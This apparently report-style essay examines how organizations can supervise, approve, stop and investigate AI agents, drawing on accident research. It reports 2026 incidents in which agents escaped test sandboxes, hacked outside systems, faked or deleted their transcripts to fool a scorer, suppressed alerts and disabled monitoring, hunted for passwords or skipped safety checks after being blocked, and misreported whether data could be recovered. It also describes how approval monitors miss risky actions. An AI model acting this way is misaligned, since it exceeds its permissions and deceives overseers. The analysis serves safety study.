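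People on the spot sometimes know about a problem long before any monitor does, and they are more likely to report it if they do not expect punishment. Weick and Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day the commander praised the sailor at a formal ceremony. The interruption must have been expensive, but if the commander had punished the sailor, the crew would have kept quiet about the next lost tool. Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" when it accepted responsibility for fixing faults that it shared with its testing partner. Such a culture makes errors easier to report, but someone still has to decide what to do about each report.

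Agents can raise the alarm too. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to tell a model to stop and report if it escapes during a supervised trial. Stopping is not enough if the model doesn't tell anyone. In one of the July incidents, the research model broke into a company's system and then stopped by itself, but Anthropic learned of it only from the later search. In January, Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its task. Each attempt was a warning that something was wrong, but no person received a message. The online shop could send its owner a notice whenever an agent gives up, asks to stop or finds that it can reach something it shouldn't. These notices would be few enough for the owner to read them all.

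However, the shop should not assume that nothing is wrong because it has received no notice. Replit's agent misreported whether its user could recover the data, and Claude Mythos 5 insisted that real systems were simulated. Agents' reports can add to what monitors and people find, but an agent that has misjudged its situation will not always detect that there is something to report.

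## Who approves actions and who can stop them

A warning is useful only if someone who receives it has the authority to stop the agent. Perrow thought it was unusually hard to decide who should have that authority in a hazardous system. In a tightly coupled system, faults spread so fast that staff have to respond at once and in a fixed way, and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Such a system needs central control and drilled responses. In a complex system, only the operators closest to an unexpected combination of faults can work out what is happening, so they need freedom to depart from the drill. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central control and local freedom together, which Perrow calls "difficult, and perhaps impossible" in *Accidents, Normal*. He found that designers and managers usually chose central control and neglected the advantages of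 local judgement.

The shop has the same problem on a small scale. If only the owner is allowed to stop an agent, a deletion that starts at 3 a.m. will finish before the owner wakes up. But if every employee can stop one, someone who knows only about stock orders might interrupt a job that the payment system depends on. With agents, the operator closest to the fault is often the agent itself, a complication Perrow did not have to consider.

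### How the carriers divided authority

The high-reliability researchers replied that an organization can have both arrangements if it uses them at different times. In "Working in Practice but Not in Theory" (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described organizations that followed rank and written procedure in routine work. When the pace rose, authority passed to whoever had the relevant skill, whatever their rank. For certain known emergencies, everyone had a rehearsed role. One senior naval officer suggested to Rochlin and colleagues that these patterns were like "overlays" on the formal chain of command, and many officers changed roles several times a day. Officers from different departments argued out the next day's flying plan, and a superior gave a direct order only in the rare case of an impasse.

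Under this system, even the lowest-ranking sailor has a duty to halt flight operations when necessary, although superiors may review and criticize the decision afterwards. Training keeps this freedom from causing chaos, because crews practise the same responses so often that a junior sailor who decides alone will usually do what the captain would have ordered.

La Porte and Consolini also praised a rule that whoever notices a problem owns it until they solve it or find someone who can. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that this works only where coupling is loose. Its counterexample is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing 193 people. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how their choices affected one another.

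An agent that is responsible for a problem until it is solved can be dangerous in the same way. The agent at PocketOS tried to fix a mismatched password by deleting a storage volume. Organizations can therefore safely give agents and junior employees much more authority to stop work than to fix problems on their own initiative.

### When a person approves each action

Organizations control what agents do in three main ways, which they often combine:

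| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Actions that look wrong to someone who knows the business | Most dangerous commands, if the reviewer is tired or hurried | Staff time, and delay while the agent waits |
| Automated rules or a second model approve, and people handle exceptions | Most plainly destructive commands | Actions that the user appears to have permitted | Some computing, and some harmless actions blocked |
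| The agent acts freely within limits | Anything outside the limits, however the agent justifies it | Harm within the limits | Setting up and maintaining the limits, and tasks that the agent can no longer do |

Suppose the shop's bug-fixing agent takes 200 actions an hour and an employee spends 20 seconds reviewing each one. Reviewing an hour's actions takes 67 minutes, so one reviewer cannot keep up with one agent. If the agent waits for each review, an hour of its work takes more than two hours. At $60 an hour, the reviewer costs the shop $67 for each hour of agent work.

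People approve almost every action that an agent asks to take. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 engineering article from Anthropic, reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic later gave a figure of 97 percent. These rates do not prove that people are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of them.

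Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer keeping pace with an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would reach the fiftieth prompt in 15 minutes.

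The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer responsible for a live customer database would probably catch more dangerous commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated system. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

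People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of those rejections probably reflect preferences about the work rather than concern about danger, but someone who reads a plan at least has to think about the whole job. The shop's owner might learn more from a one-page plan for clearing old records than from 200 separate prompts, as long as something then checks that the agent follows it.

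People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to a summary of the study, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have learned which moments need attention. But part of the difference could also arise because users who approve every action can stop one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt.

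### When a second model approves

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these approval prompts. It allows a fixed list of actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. A second model decides whether to allow the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

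In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and it did as well late in a session as early. Adding a person would have raised the share only to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed. The testers did worse on those commands than on the ones the model blocked, catching 5 percent compared with about 15 percent, perhaps because some dangerous commands looked harmless.

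Agents' real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones. In Anthropic's test, the system missed 17 percent of 52 risky actions that agents had actually attempted. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

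The system checks actions in two stages. A quick first filter missed only 6.6 percent of risky actions but flagged 8.5 percent of harmless ones. At 200 actions an hour, that would be about 17 false alarms an hour. A slower second check reduces false alarms to fewer than one an hour but lets more risky actions through, raising the miss rate to 17 percent. That may be a sensible trade for ordinary coding, but for commands that touch the only copy of its orders, the shop should prefer the stricter first filter and have an employee look at whatever it flags.

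Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use, but only in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment suggests that such reviews will work only if reviewers see few commands and have time to examine each one.

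### When the agent acts within limits

The remaining option is to decide in advance what an agent may do and let it work within those limits without asking. Examples include the shop's refund caps and a sandbox, which confines an agent's commands to an isolated part of the computer. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users can also turn off the permission checks without setting any limits in their place, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way.

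Limits partly resolve Perrow's dilemma. The organization sets them centrally and software enforces them faster than a person could, while the agent and the employee using it make all the decisions within them. Aircraft carrier crews achieved something similar through training. But an organization cannot set good limits for dangers it has not anticipated.

Most organizations will need to let agents run on their own for some work and have a person approve each step for the rest. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode and checks in when necessary, but returns to approving each step when the work affects other teams. This division is reasonable because mistakes that affect only the engineer's own project are easier to find and undo.

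### Why supervision decays

The testers' declining attention fits what the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She pointed out that engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, although they need those skills most when the automation fails.

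Later researchers measured the problem and named it automation complacency, meaning that people pay less attention to a machine because it usually works. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. The problem largely disappeared when watching the engines was their only task. Later studies found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and found that practice alone did not cure it.

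Supervisors may therefore pay less attention to a more reliable agent. An organization can counter this by including harmless test cases, such as fake dangerous commands, among the actions an employee reviews each day, which gives the employee a reason to keep reading. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

David Woods, who studies how people and automation work together at Ohio State University, argues that designers should treat agents as partners in joint work rather than start by asking people to watch them. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, a set of slides from December 2025, he says people should be able to see what an agent is about to do and redirect it in time. His main evidence is Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems had counteracted pilots' attempts to recover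 and hidden the misbehaviour of other systems. Some had compensated for another system's fault until the aircraft was harder to recover. Pilots could then receive control late and abruptly, without clearly knowing which system controlled what.

A person who takes over from an agent after several hundred actions is in much the same position. The agent could make the handover easier by keeping a short record of what it has changed, what is half finished and what it intends to do next. Woods also warns about having people monitor automation that monitors other automation, which is what they would do if a second model approved the agent's actions. The shop's owner would see the commands that the second model blocked but not the ones it wrongly allowed, so somebody should also regularly read a sample of the allowed commands.

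The 18 cases cannot show how often automation prevented accidents, since the researchers chose flights on which something had gone wrong. Woods concedes that some of the tools he proposes, such as diagrams of what each agent will do next, exist only as custom examples. Neither limitation affects his point about handovers, because the pilots' difficulties came from receiving control too late and with too little information.

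### Aegis and Patriot

Two American air defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, offer a rare comparison of how organizations use similar automation. Both can detect, track and fire at incoming targets with little human involvement. On July 3, 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy then overhauled the training of Aegis crews and adopted many of the practices of high-reliability organizations, according to Dietterich's essay *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), which cites *Army of None* (2018) by the defence analyst Paul Scharre.

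In Scharre's account, Aegis crews treat automation as a way of carrying out their captain's decisions. The captain sets rules in advance for which kinds of target the system may engage and how much it may do without a person, and a switch can prevent any weapon from firing. Army Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq trusted the machine more readily. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes both shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures (CNAS 2017). Before the F-18 was shot down, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired, so the order in effect authorized a launch the officer did not intend.

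The two services differed in more than training. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriots in Iraq faced nine missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. A system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. *Machine Failing* also attributes the Vincennes disaster largely to how the Navy had developed its software, which better crew training could not fully correct.

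The Navy has also had a serious accident since its reforms. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F-18 over the Red Sea, though both crew members survived. The Navy's investigation criticized a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", its term for crew members speaking up when a superior seems to be making a mistake. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University that compares the two systems, concludes that an organization can reduce people's tendency to trust machines too much, but that accidents remain possible, especially under stress. The comparison is good evidence that training and doctrine change how people use automation, but there have been too few accidents to measure how much this reduces the risk.

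### Whether an agent can be a mindful operator

Weick and Sutcliffe call people "mindful" when they notice small signs of trouble and revise their view of the situation. An agent that could do this would help with the review problem, because it is present at every action and does not get tired. There is some evidence that agents can do this. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, by ai-agent-economy, reports that in Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. One of the three Claude models in the July incidents also stopped on its own when it recognized that its target was real.

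An agent that stops to ask a question has not necessarily noticed a danger, though. It may just not know which of two designs the user prefers. The other two models in July saw strong signs that they were attacking real systems and explained them away. Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour contains less dramatic examples of agents treating a sign that they should stop as an obstacle. One agent hit a login error and began searching through settings files for other passwords. Another failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check.

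Woods traces this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about literal-minded machines in 1950. A machine that cannot tell whether its picture of the world is correct will take actions that suit the picture but may do harm in the real world. People make this mistake too, but an agent that works alone has no equivalent of a carrier crew's dozen listeners, who may each have a slightly different picture of the situation.

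Organizations should therefore give agents the authority to stop work, as Dietterich proposed, but not rely on them to use it. An agent that needlessly halts its own task wastes some time, whereas one that needlessly halts a shop's checkout page may cost the shop a day's sales. Organizations could limit an agent's authority to pausing its own task and asking a person to consider any wider stop.

### What a stop rule contains

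A usable rule names the people who may stop an agent at any hour. For the shop, they should include the owner, the engineer who looks after the database, and whoever is on call. Anyone else can raise an alarm, but a named person has to decide whether to stop the agent. Restarting an agent should require more authority than stopping it, because whoever restarts it needs to know that someone has fixed the problem that led to the stop.

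The organization should set the threshold in advance, so that staff do not have to decide during an incident what counts as serious, as OpenAI's staff had to on June 27. In Claude Code, for example, if the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the agent must ask a person for approval, and if no one is available, the program ends.

The 20-block limit suits short sessions better than long ones. If the second model wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, an agent that does nothing wrong will reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average, or 25 hours at 200 actions an hour. A limit on blocks per hour would work better for long tasks. For actions that could destroy something irreplaceable, such as deleting the live database, one attempt should be enough to stop the agent.

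The right threshold depends on what a stop costs and what it could prevent. If stopping costs *C*, an accident would cost *L*, and stopping would certainly prevent it, then a person should stop the agent whenever the probability of an accident is greater than

*C* / *L*

If the shop loses $100 of work by stopping an agent and would lose $50,000 in an accident, the threshold for stopping is a 1 in 500 chance of an accident. An employee who follows this rule may stop the agent hundreds of times for each accident prevented. If the owner complains about the false alarms, employees will wait until they are nearly certain, which is far too late here. The rule therefore has to state that nobody will suffer for a false alarm, and the owner has to honor that the first time a stop turns out to be expensive. The calculation changes when stopping is itself risky, as it is halfway through moving a database,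 so the rule should list the jobs that staff must bring to a safe point before stopping the agent.

Finally, people have to rehearse stopping an agent. The technicians on the submarine Greeneville had a duty to question their commander but didn't when it mattered. Once a month, the shop could have an employee stop an agent in the middle of a harmless job, without warning the others, and time how long it takes. The exercise should include cancelling the agent's passwords, checking that any programs it started have also stopped, and finishing or undoing its work by hand. Junior employees should take a turn, since they are the most likely to hesitate.

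## Commercial pressure and learning from accidents

Rehearsals, careful reviews and stops that turn out to be unnecessary take time that staff could spend on work that earns money. Both schools therefore treat resources and incentives as decisive, but they disagree about whether an organization can resist the pressure to produce.

Perrow doubted that most organizations could. In *Normal Accidents* he compared airlines with merchant shipping. Airlines lose customers after a crash, their passengers include politicians and executives, and news of the crash spreads within hours. In shipping, owners pressed captains to keep to schedule in bad weather, insurance covered much of the loss, and the dead were mostly sailors whom the public never heard about. Perrow called shipping an "error-inducing" system because its incentives defeated efforts to make it safer.

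As in shipping, much of the harm from the AI laboratories' incidents of 2026 fell on outside companies, some of which had not noticed it. Imagin a hypothetical case, a pause in testing would cost a developer $10 million and make a serious accident one percentage point less likely. If the accident would cost the developer $100 million and outsiders $2 billion, the pause would save the developer an expected $1 million, and the developer and outsiders together $21 million. The total savings would exceed the cost of the pause, but the developer would lose money by pausing unless a court or regulator made it pay for the harm to outsiders too.

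Kroll and colleagues use Boeing's 737 MAX to illustrate business pressure. Boeing added a new subsystem and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues also warn that risk management can become an end in itself, so that staff complete every form without making anything safer.

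Sagan added that organizations learn less from accidents than they think. The causes are often ambiguous, the people who write the official account may be protecting themselves, and secrecy keeps lessons from reaching those who need them. High-reliability theorists answer that leaders can rank safety above output and pay for the training and spare staff this requires, and that outsiders with the power to demand changes hold leaders to that commitment.

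Both sides could cite the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open there about eighteen months before one did at Three Mile Island. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The regulator had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until February 2002. The owner investigated and blamed management's focus on production. The regulator had failed to prevent the damage, but it then kept the plant closed for two years.

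### What the developers gave up

In spring 2026, before its roughly month-long freeze in April, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized models for their written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments, rebuilt the software behind them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review.

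Anthropic's security team began a second effort the same month because the company's use of agents was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

This is good evidence for the high-reliability side, because Anthropic gave up output before any public accident forced it to. But the company looked for problems mainly where it expected them. It later admitted that "what this work missed was evaluations," especially those run by outside firms. The earliest break-in it discovered in July dated from April, when both efforts were starting.

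After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some still needed a manual review at the end of August.

OpenAI slowed down after its accident because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the company's risk framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved its research onto more secure systems one project at a time.

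It delayed Astra's release as well. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer had slowed its own model over such concerns. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays" but gives no total, and TechSpot noted that the company had not said when the slowdown started or when normal work would resume. The delay was not very long, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by December.

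A continuing expense is better evidence of a company's priorities than a short pause during a scandal. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If an experiment with agents uses $1 million of computing, monitoring it costs about $200,000 more, and managers will have a reason to cut that expense whenever budgets are tight.

Competition makes such costs harder to bear. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. In its new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns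 on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

Anthropic's argument may be true, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. By the end of August, Anthropic was calling for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Its April freeze suggests that a company can stop part of its work for a month on its own and still compete, though halting all training of its best models would be a much harder test.

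### Announced measures and tested ones

On August 26, OpenAI announced a longer list of changes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It is separating risky work from the internet and from other internal systems. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools. New rules cover when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task instead of looking for a way around it.

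An announcement shows what a company intends, and few of the measures have had a public test:

| Measure | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's repair of training environments | Partial. A model trained on flawed environments behaved much worse in simulations than its public models, but some flawed environments still got through |
| Anthropic's hardening of its test environments | Partial. A search of recent internal tests found no escapes from its own isolation software, but models had made use of several faulty settings |
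| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Mixed. It catches the July attack in retrospect, but outside testers found new weaknesses |
| OpenAI's rules on escalation and stopping | No results in the announcement |
| OpenAI's training on broken tasks | No results in the announcement |

OpenAI could probably have prevented much of the damage with protections that it was already giving its customers. After the attack, it built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems while working on the same hacking exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, which OpenAI had not used in the July tests. But OpenAI designed this test in hindsight, and the effect might be smaller on other tasks.

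In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March and also found vulnerabilities. Such tests are meant to find weaknesses, and both companies deserve credit for allowing them. But monitoring that a couple of people can get around in three weeks should not be the only safeguard against thousands of agents.

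GPT-6.2 Astra also cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's December tests. This is encouraging, but one company's tests can't show whether any of OpenAI's changes led to this result, or which ones did.

### How one company's accident teaches another

In a blameless review, investigators ask why an action looked sensible to the person who took it, instead of deciding whom to punish. Organizations that use these reviews usually make exceptions for recklessness and deliberate harm. The review also has to explain why people decided as they did. An outside company would learn most from knowing why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue on June 27, but OpenAI's published account gives the decision without the reasoning.

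The wording of official accounts can also be self-protective. OpenAI wrote in its August 26 post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it published the same day, it wrote "could" instead of "should". This small difference matters to anyone deciding whether the company was at fault.

Disclosure worked well in July. Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, which led to disclosures by three other organizations in less than three weeks. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records and report three incidents on July 30. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed another on August 4. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Meta had also reported an agent escaping its test environment, and the UK institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions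 by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they have left undisclosed. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. The rest may have been minor, but other developers could still have learned from them.

Public databases cannot fill this gap, because most of them depend on news reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize news coverage. Its entry for the summer's events, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the attack to "an AI agent", although about 700 agents took part. The entry would help somebody count incidents, but it lacks the detail an engineer would need to prevent one.

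In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of incidents into system factors such as training and the system prompt, contextual factors such as the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads its situation or makes a bad decision. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, including its reasoning, as well as documentation of the system and details of its tools. Voluntary incident databases usually lack this information because developers consider it sensitive.

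Companies report some incidents to METR confidentially. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a collection of incidents drawn from these reports, public documents and METR's own tests. The closest equivalent in aviation is much larger and gives people a reason to take part. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize somebody who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but employees of AI companies have no comparable protection.

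The nuclear industry built its own system after Three Mile Island, where the warning from Davis-Besse had never reached the operators. In 1979 American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects reports of mishaps from every plant and sends the lessons to the others. Its teams, which include engineers from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn one another's grades, and a bad one can raise a plant's insurance premium. But the public never sees the grades, so outsiders can't easily check whether the inspectors are too lenient with their colleagues.

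The political scientist Joseph Rees called the utilities "hostages of each other", because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers are in a similar position, but two differences make an AI version of INPO harder to build. Most utilities had separate territories, so they did not compete for customers, while AI developers are direct rivals with secrets to protect. The utilities also had a regulator that could close a plant if its owner ignored INPO's advice. Without such a regulator, an AI developer that received a bad grade could leave the organization.

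### Who investigates

METR wants companies to keep a systematic record of incidents and to have outsiders lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal, which METR made in July, before its own inquiry at OpenAI. Investigators would ask what led the agents to misbehave, which parts of training encouraged it, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

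The inquiry that followed was much narrower. METR sent two employees, along with one from Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, shows what stronger powers look like:

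| | METR's proposal | METR at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| System involved | Investigators can run every model | They could not run the main model | Takes control of the wreckage and flight recorders |
| Records | Complete transcripts, and searches of the training data | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, but not the earlier incidents in training | Can demand documents by subpoena |
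| Staff | Interviews | Staff answered questions | Can compel testimony |
| Scope | Causes and planned fixes | Seven questions about agents' behaviour, mostly over one week in July | Decides for itself |
| Publication | Shares findings with the public | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Publishes its own report |

METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, its planned fixes or the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with developers and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. This concern influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions,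 although it stands by its findings.

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen both the dates and the questions. They also disliked that the investigators relied heavily on AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, because copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Some argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can edit it.

The objection about scope is the most serious. METR published a detailed account of what the agents did, and OpenAI's right to redact seems to have done little damage to it. But METR could not examine why staff had let the test continue or whether the fixes would work, which are the questions that matter most to other organizations that run agents. An inquiry by invitation is still much better than none, as long as readers do not mistake it for the kind of investigation that follows an air crash.

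### What the law requires

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to report incidents with agents. Stan reported that in October, after Anthropic told the White House about its models' activity on government websites, officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, but Congress has not written that into law. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill mentioned in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the federal government. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus* describes a planned Senate inquiry into OpenAI. The inquiry's chairman sent the company 16 questions.

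California has a reporting law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In the fourth, a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

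The California law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, so KQED's report that the law excludes this kind of evaluation seems too strong. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked contained small successful fakes. These findings strengthen the case that the law applied, although the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. A court would still have to decide whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

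A developer should not have to resolve such questions before it reports. Arnold and Llerena propose that unexpected behaviour and serious security failures should trigger a report even if nobody was hurt, and that the duty to report should cover models that only the developer uses. To reduce the burden, a company could send a short notice first and the details later. They also point out that a company has a reason to make its risk assessments less thorough if it must report only what they reveal and no law sets a minimum standard for them.

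The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, OpenAI has already used this procedure for an incident involving a German wiki. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

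The Commission is also planning investigations. Their outcome may depend on the Act's research exemption, which some lawyers think covers tests of unreleased models. If they are right, European law, like California's, does not cover models during the period when developers run them with the fewest safeguards.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is meanwhile suing OpenAI under older and broader laws. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, filed the case in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its safety practices, which would violate a law against unfair business practices. The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up related profits, and penalize the OpenAI Foundation and the company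 it controls $2,500 each per violation.

If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the computing METR used in its inquiry. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to the public, as California courts have done in other cases. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

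OpenAI responds that every major AI laboratory faces this problem and that the state is singling the company out. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state has not yet proved its allegations in court.

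The case turns part of the debate between Perrow and his critics into a legal question. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A normal accident is by definition one that designers did not foresee, so a company in OpenAI's position has a reason to call its accident normal. The warnings of May and June make that description hard to defend for the attack as a whole, although the specific software flaws the agents used to escape were new.

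The lawsuit may also discourage the openness that helped other companies in July. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including one from October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company's lawyers could advise it to publish less next time. Aviation has a partial solution. American courts cannot use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the underlying facts. Lawmakers could give AI incident reports similar protection and still let the state sue over the conduct they describe.

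### The company that buys its agents

An ordinary company can do little of what the developers did in 2026. The online shop cannot move 150 engineers to security, inspect the model's training or freeze the supplier's work. It may not learn of an incident, because California's law requires a report to the state rather than to customers. Before it signs a contract, the shop therefore has to ask for whatever it wants to know.

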